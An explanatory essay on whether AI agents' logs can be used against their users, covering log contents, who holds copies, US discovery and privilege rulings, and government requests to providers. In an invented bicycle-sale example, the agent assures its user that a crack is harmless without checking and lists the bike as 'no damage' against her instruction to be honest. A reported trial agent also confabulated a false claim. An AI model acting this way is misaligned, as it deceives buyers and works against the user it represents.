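# Should AI agents keep logs that can be used against their own users?

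## What an agent's log contains and who can demand it

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks for someone by using tools such as email, web browsers and payment accounts. It usually runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot and can look the same on screen. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next message, while an agent takes a goal, chooses the steps and performs them, often without checking back. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), illustrates the difference with travel planning, where a chatbot drafts an itinerary and an agent compares prices across booking sites and pays with the stored card.

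The user is the person who instructs the agent, and may be a consumer, an employee or a company officer. The provider is the company that runs the agent, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. As the agent works, the software around it saves a log of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and their results, and in some systems the reasoning that the model writes out. Some agents need logins, bank records, health information or old correspondence to do their work. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent can use such material to infer things the user never disclosed, such as financial distress or immigration status. The log can contain both the material and the inferences.

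People want agents to be both auditable and loyal, but it is hard to have both. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on agent risks from a scientific meeting in Singapore, define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during the task and afterwards. Loyalty matters because someone who acts for another person normally has a duty to put that person's interests first within the task, and many users will expect the same of an agent. Yet a log complete enough to show that an agent misled a buyer would also show what the user knew, asked and approved, and a court can order whoever holds the log to hand it over (compelled disclosure). Most people would consider a human assistant disloyal for writing down every conversation with the boss, adding guesses about the boss's motives and filing the notes with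 an outside company, but an assistant who kept no notes would be very hard to check.

### What goes into the record

The fullest log is the one Bengio and colleagues recommend to developers, which records the inputs, the tool calls with their parameters, the outputs, the outcomes and the reasoning traces. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, for example to search a mailbox or post an advertisement, and the parameters are the details of that request, such as the search words or the asking price. The reasoning traces are meant to cover how the agent split up the goal, how retrieved information affected its choices and which plans it rejected. A record of rejected plans is unusual, because people rarely write down what they considered and didn't do. Bengio and colleagues also warn that such a log needs its own protection, because the sensitive inputs it holds make it a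 target for attackers.

Commercial products already record much of this. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), which covers agents that organisations build inside ChatGPT, lists the start and the completion or failure of every run, the messages the agent writes, its requests to connected apps, and each time it reads, writes or deletes a stored memory. By default a person must approve any action that changes something in another system, so approvals are also worth logging. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single transcript per agent session, available to business customers, that combines prompts, responses and tool-call content with timestamps and the user's verified email address.

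An agent's log doesn't have to include what users wrote. Many developers record what their software does by following the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of a tool, but makes the arguments passed to it and the result it returned opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Instructions, inputs and outputs are also left out by default. A log on these settings would show that an agent called a weather tool at a certain time, but not the city or the forecast. Developers who want the content can put it in the log, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the log, so that the people who maintain the software don't need access to what users wrote.

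Somebody decides what a log can later be used to prove, usually long before any dispute. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a teaching text from a trade publication on electronic evidence, works through the choices in a model essay. They include whether to keep records for 30 days or 400, whether to log every request or one in a hundred, and whether to store the prompt or only a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can read the text back. In the essay's best example, a company logs the approver's name but not the time between showing the request and receiving the click, so it can prove that a person approved the request but not how long that person looked at it. The essay also claims that operators make these choices with their own legal defence in mind, but an imagined tutor in the same text persuades its author to drop the claim. The tutor seems right, since engineers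 have ordinary reasons to record less, such as cost and speed, and the gap in the evidence is the same whatever the reason.

### Who holds a copy

An agent's activity may be recorded in several overlapping logs held by different parties, so a user who deletes one may leave the others untouched.

Some of the log data is stored on the user's own device. Anthropic's *Data storage* says the company's desktop app does not encrypt the conversations it keeps there, so their protection depends on whether the user has turned on full-disk encryption. The app also keeps separate files of technical events, including its connections to outside tools.

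The provider often has a copy as well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* warns that the company's servers may keep a user's messages and the context of a task even if the agent does the task on the user's own computer. The provider's copy can be detailed. An earlier OpenAI product, since withdrawn, navigated web pages by taking screenshots, except while the user took over the browser to type a password. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company kept the screenshots and browsing history until the user deleted the chat, and then for up to 90 days more. For files in a deleted project, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives a period of 30 days, unless "security or legal obligations require longer retention". Sometimes the user and the provider hold different records. With Anthropic's research app, conversation history and files stay on the user's computer while the company stores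 logs of the calls to its model, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*.

An employee who uses an agent at work should assume that the employer can read the record. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell this access openly, and both list eDiscovery, the collection of electronic evidence for legal cases, among its uses. With the withdrawn ChatGPT agent, employers could export the conversation but not the agent's individual actions or reasoning. With OpenAI's current workplace agents, they can see a trace of every run. OpenAI keeps these compliance logs for 30 days, during which entries can be added but not edited, and employers who want to keep them longer can download them continuously. Some records exist only from the day the employer turns recording on. Anthropic's *Visibility* advises customers to do this before giving anyone access, because earlier activity can't be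 added to the record later.

The websites an agent visits also keep their own server records. Today an agent typically uses the credentials its user gave it, so it appears to the site to be the user, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note. Bengio and colleagues describe cryptographic signatures that an agent attaches to its web requests, which let a site confirm that a request came from the agent. If a site doesn't use them, its records will attribute anything the agent posted to the user, and the agent's own log may be the only evidence that the user didn't write it.

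### An invented example: Mara's bicycle

Agents already sell second-hand goods, at least in trials. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees over one week. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, without asking the employees to approve any of them. One item was a folding bicycle about ten years old, which the seller's agent fairly described as needing some care.

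Mara is invented, and so is everything that happens to her here. She sells used bicycles through an agent that has access to her email and to her account on an online marketplace. A buyer pays $400 for a touring bike. Three weeks later the frame breaks at a crack, the buyer is hurt, and the buyer sues Mara for hiding the damage. The agent's log for the morning of the listing has eight entries:

1. **09:02, instruction.** Mara asks the agent to sell the blue touring bike for about $400 and to describe its wear honestly.
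2. **09:03, retrieved files.** The agent searches her mailbox for the original receipt and opens fourteen messages, one of them from a medical clinic.
3. **09:06, question.** Mara asks whether a hairline crack near the pedals is anything to worry about.
4. **09:06, answer.** The agent replies that marks like this are usually only in the paint. It has looked nothing up.
5. **09:08, written reasoning.** The agent notes that the user probably wants the crack left out so that the price holds.
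6. **09:08, tool call.** The agent drafts a listing with the parameters "price: 400" and "condition: no damage".
7. **09:11, approval.** Mara clicks "Approve" once.
8. **09:12, result.** The marketplace is slow to respond, the agent sends the listing again, and two copies go live.

Entry 3 does Mara the most harm. Fraud generally requires that the seller knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and this entry proves that Mara had seen the crack before the sale. Entries 6 and 7 supply the rest of the buyer's case by showing a false statement and Mara's approval of it. The approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the log doesn't show when she opened the draft. She may have studied it for nearly three minutes or clicked without reading it.

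Entry 5 also hurts her, though it deserves the least weight. It is a model's guess about her state of mind, based on a question that an honest seller might also ask. Agents sometimes write false things about the people they represent. In Project Deal, one agent told another that it had been busy moving into a new home, which Anthropic describes as confabulated. A jury may still read the note as an insider's account of Mara deciding to lie.

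Entries 1 and 4 help Mara. In entry 1 she asked for honesty, and in entry 4 the agent told her, with no basis, that the crack was probably harmless. Read with entry 6, they suggest that the agent wrote "no damage" against her instructions and that she failed to catch it, which is carelessness rather than fraud. If the buyer's lawyer obtains entries 3, 6 and 7 without these two, she looks much worse than she should. On OpenTelemetry's default settings, the log would contain nothing she or the agent wrote, including her question and her instruction, but the marketplace would still have "no damage" under her name.

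Entries 2 and 8 concern only the agent's conduct. An engineer or a safety auditor would want both, because an agent that opens fourteen emails to find one receipt, or posts the same advertisement twice, has a fault that will affect other users. The buyer has no legitimate use for either. But entry 2 also shows that Mara has been in touch with a clinic, so even a record of the agent's behaviour can expose private information about its user.

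### How other people can get the log

The routes below come from United States law, where most disputes over AI records have arisen so far. The main one in a civil case is discovery, in which each side must give the other its relevant documents. In federal court, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. Most state courts, where a dispute over a bicycle would normally be heard, apply a similar test. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, concludes from early rulings that prompts, outputs and activity logs get no special exemption. The buyer could therefore ask Mara for entries 3 to 7. Her lawyer could fairly object that entry 2 is irrelevant, and that a demand for every conversation she has ever had with the agent is disproportionate.

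The buyer's lawyer can subpoena people and companies outside the lawsuit. A subpoena is a formal demand, backed by the court's authority, to testify or produce records, and the recipient may ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. A subpoena would probably get the listing from the marketplace. Getting the log from the agent's provider may be harder, because a federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what some companies may disclose about their users' communications. But the lawyer may not need the provider, because discovery covers documents a party controls as well as those she possesses. If Mara can export the log from her account, the court can order her to do it.

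In a criminal investigation, the police can ask a judge for a warrant to search for and seize evidence. To get it, they must show probable cause, meaning good reason to think that they will find evidence of a crime. They can serve the warrant on the provider without involving the user. Mara would face one only if the police suspected fraud or something worse.

Once a person can reasonably expect a lawsuit, they have a duty to preserve anything that may be relevant to it. K&L Gates advises clients at that point to turn off automatic deletion and export their chat histories. Mara's duty starts when the buyer's angry letter arrives, if not earlier. If she deletes entry 3 after that, the court can penalise her for the deletion itself. A judge can also issue a preservation order, which forbids deleting certain records and may bind a provider as well as a user.

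Privilege, by contrast, is a legal rule that keeps certain communications out of evidence even when they are relevant. The best-known example covers confidential exchanges between clients and their lawyers about legal advice. Mara's question about the crack doesn't qualify, since the agent is not a lawyer and she wasn't asking about the law. Work product is a related protection for material that a party or their lawyer prepares for litigation. The other side can obtain this material only by showing a substantial need, and a lawyer's own opinions have stronger protection. Work product protection can't cover any of the eight entries, because on the morning of the listing nobody expected a lawsuit. The case would be harder if Mara later responded to the buyer's letter by asking her agent to draft a timeline of the sale for her lawyer. ComplexDiscovery reports that two US rulings on AI and privilege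 in 2026 came out a week apart with opposite results.

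## How chatbot records have been used against the people who wrote them

Most people whose chatbot conversations have turned up in court had no legal privilege to claim. They had asked an everyday or incriminating question, and someone with a reason to use the record obtained it. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, reviewed public records and local news stories for The Washington Post and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. The count is a poor measure of how often this happens, because police and the parties to a civil case don't have to present in court all the evidence they gather. A conversation that led a suspect to confess or a plaintiff to settle may never appear in a public file.

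The cases that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe all concern conversations. Neither those cases nor the rulings discussed below depended on an agent's record of its own actions, so no judge in them had to decide what a tool call proves or how far to trust a model's guess about its user's motives. They are still relevant to agents, because an agent's log usually contains the same kind of conversation along with the agent's actions. In the invented case of Mara's bicycle, for example, the most damaging entry was a question she typed.

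### Searches of the user's own device

One night in August 2025, someone damaged 17 cars in a campus parking lot in Springfield, Missouri. Around 3:47 a.m., Ryan Schaefer, a student at Missouri State University, asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in if he had smashed up several cars, and later asked whether there was "any way they could know it was me". Police woke him the following month, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They arrested him several days later based on what he had typed. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years of probation.

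Schaefer could have refused to let police search the phone. The Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches, generally means that police need a warrant to look through a phone without its owner's permission. Michael Price, a litigator at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that most people consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes what looks like the same case as an example of police reading chats on a device instead of asking the company for them. Stricter rules for OpenAI would therefore not have helped Schaefer. The record also does not seem to have been misused, since the owners of 17 cars had a fair interest in learning who was responsible and the chat accurately showed this.

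### Discovery from the user

A voluntary search also hurt a Michigan tyre salesman's case. His former employer had sued him for soliciting its customers after he moved to a rival. After several months of discovery, his lawyer offered a complete search of his devices to show transparency. The employer found a conversation, held after the lawsuit began, in which he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could retrieve an email he had deleted a year earlier, even with a subpoena. The email was gone from his account, but the employer learned from the chat that it had existed and that he was worried about it. The employer argued that he had tampered with evidence and that the chat undermined his claim that he had never signed a noncompete agreement electronically. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information. She awarded the employer its legal fees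 for the extra work he had caused, in an amount still to be set, and let the case continue.

In 2023 a boy identified in court filings as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that their apps had caused years of addiction and mental health problems. The companies deny this. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put some of them into the public record. In one, from October 2024, when he was 14, he asked what his father had meant by telling him that he would get a million-dollar settlement and asking what would make him happy if that didn't. By late July 2026 he had settled with three of the companies and dropped the claim against Meta, partly because his lawyers doubted that he could get through a trial lasting weeks. One of those lawyers says the chats did not affect the outcome.

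Someone who sues over damage to their mental health can expect the other side to ask for evidence of it. A defence lawyer might say that the question about the settlement suggests a money motive, but it could at least as easily be a child failing to understand a parent. Exposing the chat was harmful whether or not it proved anything, and a boy of 14 is unlikely to have considered, when he typed it, that it might have to be handed over in a lawsuit.

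The user in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, was the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games publisher. Krafton bought the studio behind the game Subnautica in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. In 2025, when a sequel was coming and the extra payment looked likely, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying it. The chatbot first answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel, then helped draw up a strategy for taking control of the studio. Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders that July and said it had good cause. In March 2026 the court ruled that it had none, ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive, and extended the period in which the studio could earn the payment.

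Courts usually have to infer a company's motive from its conduct, but here the judge could read about the aim in records that predated the dismissals, which made Krafton's later explanations hard to believe. The chats may not have decided the case, since internal messages supported the same conclusion. Still, they are the closest of the conversations in this section to an agent's log, because they contain a plan that the company later carried out in part. If an agent had carried it out, a single file could have contained the motive, the plan and each step taken.

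### Notes for a defence: *United States v. Heppner*

Users have had more room to dispute the use of their chatbot records when they wrote them to prepare for a legal fight. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) considered whether such conversations are privileged during a criminal investigation, and he believed the case was the first in the country to raise that question.

In October 2025 a grand jury in Manhattan indicted Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, on charges of defrauding investors in the company GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home when he was arrested and took documents and devices, including about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had created these after he received a grand jury subpoena and it was clear that he was the target of the investigation, and they set out what he might argue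 about the facts and the law. His lawyers had not asked him to create the documents, but they said that he had typed in things he learned from them, had done it in order to talk to them, and had later given them the results. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled.

Attorney-client privilege has three elements. There must be a communication between a client and a lawyer, the two must have kept it confidential, and its purpose must be to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of the three:

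1. **A communication with a lawyer.** Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone was enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had objected that the question makes no sense, because typing into a chatbot is more like using an online word processor than like talking to somebody. Rakoff replied that using a word processor isn't privileged in itself either. On his view every recognised privilege rests on a trusting human relationship, in this case one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

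2. **Confidentiality.** Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected what they typed and what Claude answered, trained Claude on this data, and might disclose it to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality.

3. **The purpose of getting legal advice.** Rakoff called this a closer call. If the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an outside expert working for a lawyer sometimes does. Because he acted on his own, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked it, it said that it was not a lawyer and recommended finding one.

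Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but giving an unprivileged document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. The court added in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged when his lawyers told it to him, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On this reasoning, someone who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained in plain language could lose protection for the email's contents, which many clients would not expect.

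Rakoff then rejected the claim to work product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. He wrote that the appeals court above him has repeatedly said the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it covers only what a lawyer or a lawyer's agent prepares, or what would reveal the lawyer's strategy. Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents did not "reflect" their strategy when he wrote them, though they later came to "affect" it. In an earlier case in the same district, *Shih v. Petal Card*, the court had protected a party's own preparation without asking whether a lawyer directed it. Rakoff disagreed with that ruling and was not bound by it.

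Heppner also relied on a rule of criminal procedure that lets a defendant withhold documents he made himself during the investigation or for his defence. Rakoff held that the rule limits only what a defendant must hand over in discovery, and that the FBI had taken these documents under a search warrant whose validity nobody challenged. Prosecutors could therefore read pages that they might have been unable to demand from Heppner in discovery.

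The ruling let prosecutors inspect the documents but did not decide whether a jury could see them. Heppner was convicted at trial in May 2026 of securities fraud, wire fraud and other offences.

### What divides *Heppner* from the rulings for users

Rakoff announced his decision on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. The same day as the announcement, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, reached the opposite result in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her filings. According to the National Law Review, the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools, including prompts, outputs and activity logs. Patti refused. Work product protection normally survives unless a party shows the material to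 an opponent or makes it likely that an opponent will get it. In the passage quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI* (2026), Patti wrote that chatbots "are tools, not persons", so typing material into one does not disclose it to an opponent. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work-Product Protection* also reports Patti's warning that a stricter rule would remove the protection for almost everyone who drafts with modern software.

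The question is much easier when a lawyer writes the prompts, as in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, an older California case. Lawyers for a group of authors had tested ChatGPT to see what it would output about their clients' books, and attached some of the results to a copyright complaint. OpenAI asked for the rest, including the tests that had failed. In 2024 a district judge held that the prompts had the strongest form of work product protection because they reflected the lawyers' thinking about how to question the system. The authors had given up that protection only for the prompts they used in the complaint. The ruling is consistent with *Heppner*.

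The fullest answer to Rakoff came from Colorado, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). The plaintiff, Archie Morgan, was also suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer. The company wanted to know which AI tool he was using so it could check whether he had exposed its confidential documents. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative", and Dominguez Braswell read this literally, so that it covers a party's own preparation. She also disputed that a privacy policy ends all expectation of confidentiality. Nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's servers, and nobody thinks Gmail users have given up all privacy. She argued that chatbot users have, if anything, a stronger claim, because companies design chatbots to invite people to confide in them.

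Morgan still lost part of the dispute. The judge made him name the tool, because he could not explain how the name would reveal his strategy, and barred him from putting the company's confidential material into ordinary consumer chatbots.

Two more courts sided with users in June 2026. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Texas Business Court protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, an ordinary commercial dispute in which the litigant did have lawyers. The judge still ordered the litigant to produce pages that were not work product and to identify every document obtained in discovery that it had shared with ChatGPT. A day later, a New York court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI on similar reasoning.

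Much of the apparent conflict disappears when privilege and work product are considered separately. Warner and Morgan had no lawyers, so they had no lawyer-client conversations to protect. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege. These decisions therefore don't contradict Rakoff's main point about privilege, that a conversation with a chatbot is not a conversation with a lawyer. His point about confidentiality is weaker because it relies on a privacy policy much like those of other online services, and Dominguez Braswell's Gmail example is a good reply to it.

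The judges disagree about whose preparation the work product doctrine protects. Rakoff says the lawyer's, and the other judges say it can be the party's. Lee and colleagues prefer a narrower explanation, that Heppner had lawyers but acted on his own, while in ordinary civil litigation there is no such gap between party and lawyer. They write that all four civil decisions distinguish *Heppner* in this way. But Patti could not have done so, because he ruled before Rakoff had published any reasons, and the Texas party had lawyers just as Heppner did. Dominguez Braswell relies on the gap, but also on the wording of the civil rule, which names the party as well as the representative. That wording seems the better explanation. McGuireWoods finds it surprising that Rakoff denied work product protection at all.

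Trial-level judges made all of these decisions, so none binds another court, and a user can't know in advance which view a judge will take. Even under the generous view, records are protected only once somebody is preparing for a dispute, so what Schaefer typed on the night of the damage would not be covered. If Mara asked her agent to write a timeline for her lawyer, Patti and Dominguez Braswell would probably protect it, while Rakoff would want to know whether the lawyer had asked for it. No judge would protect the old emails the agent used to write it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a new protection for conversations with AI, but no US court or legislature had created one when the Post published its review.

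### Demands on the provider

Governments can also request user data from the company, and they are doing so more often. OpenAI separates these requests into three kinds. Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name, email address or payments, and typically come with a subpoena. Content requests are for what the user typed, uploaded or received, and typically come with a search warrant. Emergency requests involve a danger of death or serious injury. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for 2026 and its half-yearly *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for earlier periods.

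| Requests received by OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI complied with 62 of the 75 content requests and disclosed material from 84 accounts, up from 17 a year earlier. Waldvogel and De Vynck report "more than 80 accounts", which is right for conversations and files but leaves out the 307 accounts for which OpenAI disclosed only names, payments and similar details under non-content requests. OpenAI counts national security demands separately, and the law lets it report them only as a range, in this case 0 to 249. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists 2 content requests and 20 non-content requests for the same six months.

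These numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, and a given user's chance of being affected is close to zero. But investigators can take up a new source of evidence quickly once they know it works. Google received its first warrant for the location of every phone near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Civil litigation can also reach more accounts at once than police requests have. In a copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs, although the target was the company and not its users.

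The main statute on records held by providers is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It forbids companies that offer communication or data storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications. Exceptions include disclosures that the government compels with the right legal process, disclosures the user consents to, and disclosures in some emergencies. There is no exception for a subpoena from an opponent in a civil lawsuit. Congress wrote the law with email and rented computer storage in mind, so it isn't obvious that it covers conversations with chatbots. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that it does, and that police therefore need a warrant for both the user's prompts and the model's responses. Protection for responses matters for agents because most of an agent's log is text that the user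 didn't write.

Civil opponents face other obstacles. OpenAI (2026) says it accepts civil demands only from two California courts, or from elsewhere once a California court has endorsed them. It says it will notify the user first where the law allows, and may object if a lawyer wants data about an opponent but has not exhausted attempts to get it from that person. These rules send most civil requests back to the user, who has no statutory ground for refusing them.

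In *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), a business dispute, John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used ChatGPT to write his court papers. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI directly for the prompts, uploads and outputs behind those papers, and for every conversation that mentioned the plaintiffs, their company or the claims in the case. Fischer quashed the whole subpoena. She found *Morgan* persuasive and did not use the Stored Communications Act. Her reasoning is thin on one point. She says herself that New York protects only material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation", but she doesn't separate such material from conversations unrelated to the lawsuit, which a demand for every chat mentioning a business partner could also cover.

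A criminal defendant in Manhattan had less success that month. Inner City Press (2026), a news site that covers the federal court there, reported that lawyers for a man named Kim moved on 15 June to stop a government demand to OpenAI. They said it was too broad, had the dates wrong and would reveal privileged communications. The judge told OpenAI not to comply until she had ruled. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that the court then refused to quash the warrant. It did not decide the privilege question and left Kim, who is charged with securities fraud, free to claim privilege over particular items later. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, the first known federal warrant to OpenAI came to light only in the autumn of 2025, when a court in Maine unsealed it as part of a dark web investigation.

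### The third-party doctrine after *Chatrie*

Until recently prosecutors had a broader argument for obtaining records held by companies. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to a business takes the risk that the business will pass it on, and so has no Fourth Amendment claim when the government obtains it. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1970s, *United States v. Miller*, which concerned a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland*, which concerned the numbers a person had dialled. If the doctrine had no limits, police could read anything on a company's servers without a warrant unless a statute such as the Stored Communications Act stopped them.

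The Supreme Court began to limit the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned the location records that mobile phone companies collect. The Court treated these records differently from cheques and phone numbers because they reveal far more about a person's life and because people don't really share them in the normal sense. Carrying a phone is part of modern life, and the phone creates the records automatically.

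The U.S. Supreme Court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that were near the scene, and one of them belonged to Okello Chatrie. The location data came from a Google feature that users had to switch on, so the government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share it, noting that only about a third of Google's account holders used the feature. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the argument. She wrote that almost everything people do on a phone requires some such choice, including sending an email or adding a calendar entry, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also compared the location history to a personal journal, and to the emails, documents and photographs that users regard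 as their own even when Google stores them.

This reasoning suits chatbots well. Using ChatGPT is voluntary, as turning on Google's location feature was, and a conversation is more like a journal than a list of coordinates is. But the case was about location, and the Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. Suarez and Mieczkowski therefore advise defence lawyers to pair *Chatrie* with *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 decision in which a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for the contents of stored email, even where the Stored Communications Act requires less. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to a less protective decision, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie* and looks weaker now.

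Police probably need a warrant to search the contents of a chat. An agent's log is harder to classify, because parts of it resemble email and parts resemble the list of dialled numbers in *Smith*. A court might require a warrant for police to read Mara's question about the crack, but require less for them to learn that her agent contacted a marketplace at 09:08. Mara would not lose protection just because she had never looked at the log, since the customers in *Carpenter* never looked at their location records either.

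A warrant requirement would have changed little for the defendants in this section, because the FBI had a warrant for Heppner's home and the government had one for Kim's account. It would protect users more against demands that start without a suspect, such as an order to identify every user who asked a chatbot about a certain poison. Stanford CIS cites the law professor Paul Ohm, who argues that such reverse searches probably lack a basis in the Stored Communications Act and likely violate the Fourth Amendment. The Court left the constitutional question open in *Chatrie*. It held that obtaining the location data was a search, but sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so it doesn't protect users from a former employer's lawyer or the provider itself.

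### Reports the provider makes unasked

In May 2026 OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user in Florida, Darren Zhou, who since March had repeatedly described to ChatGPT how he planned to attack and kill his former girlfriend. The FBI alerted local police, who identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages since the breakup. The police charged him with stalking and making electronic threats, and said the conversations made the threats more credible. He pleaded guilty in August, and the court sentenced him to eight years of probation. OpenAI also told the FBI about a man in Brazil who had said he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and Brazilian police arrested him.

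OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger and passes some conversations to human reviewers, who report a user if they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) limits disclosure without legal process to emergencies involving a danger of death or serious physical injury, which closely follows the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. Anthropic's threshold is lower in that it may disclose limited information to prevent serious harm to property as well as to people, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

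A duty of loyalty would not obviously forbid the report about Zhou. In most US states, even a lawyer may break a client's confidence to prevent a death or serious injury that is reasonably certain to happen. But a lawyer reports something they happen to learn, while the provider checks conversations in bulk for things to report. Price's remark that there is "no guessing" about what people intended when they typed to a chatbot explains why such checks can work, but reviewers may still mistake a fantasy or a draft of a novel for a plan.

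Companies probably file many more reports about child sexual abuse material than about threats. US law requires them to report this material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. By this count, the authorities get far more information about users from the provider's own scanning than from subpoenas and warrants.

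AI companies are under pressure to report more users to the authorities. OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the Canadian authorities about the suspect's conversations. Altman later apologised, and the families of victims have sued. The company has since promised to be more proactive about alerting the authorities. When the Post asked how many users it had reported to police, a spokesperson declined to say.

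## The case for complete logs that courts can reach

Chatbot records used against users in court have often helped other people, such as the owners of the damaged cars in Missouri. People who want agents to keep complete logs are concerned with these third parties. An agent can hurt them more directly than a chatbot can, because it takes actions itself. They argue that the people affected need a full record of what the agent did and on whose instructions, and that a court should be able to order whoever holds the record to produce it.

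The case for complete logs that courts can reach combines the views of several groups, and hardly anyone argues for all of it. Engineers and incident investigators want detailed logs so that they can find faults, and they usually imagine a small group of authorised readers. Some legal scholars worry about agents that help people break the law and then hide the evidence. Litigators assume that they can demand relevant documents. US law produces roughly the combined result by default, since plaintiffs and police can often obtain records kept for engineers.

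### What supporters want agents to record

The Singapore Consensus, a report by Bengio and colleagues, makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. It compares rules and guidance from China, the EU and elsewhere and finds them converging on three minimum requirements. The software should keep the record automatically, the record should cover enough to reconstruct how the agent reached its decisions, and a reader should be able to detect later changes. Bengio and colleagues also want users to have a readable version that shows what the agent did on their behalf. They leave open whether a court or the opposing party in a lawsuit counts as an authorised reader.

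The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical guidance many companies follow, has so far mostly asked questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". They also ask how to ensure non-repudiation (that nobody can credibly deny an action later) and how to tie each action to the human who authorised it. These are real gaps while agents still log in as their users. The project covers agents inside companies and may cover consumer agents later. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the earlier paper drew over 600 formal responses.

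The word "intent" could cause problems in court. An engineer who wants to know an agent's intent will read its written reasoning, much of which is about what the user wants, like the note about Mara's motives in the invented bicycle case.

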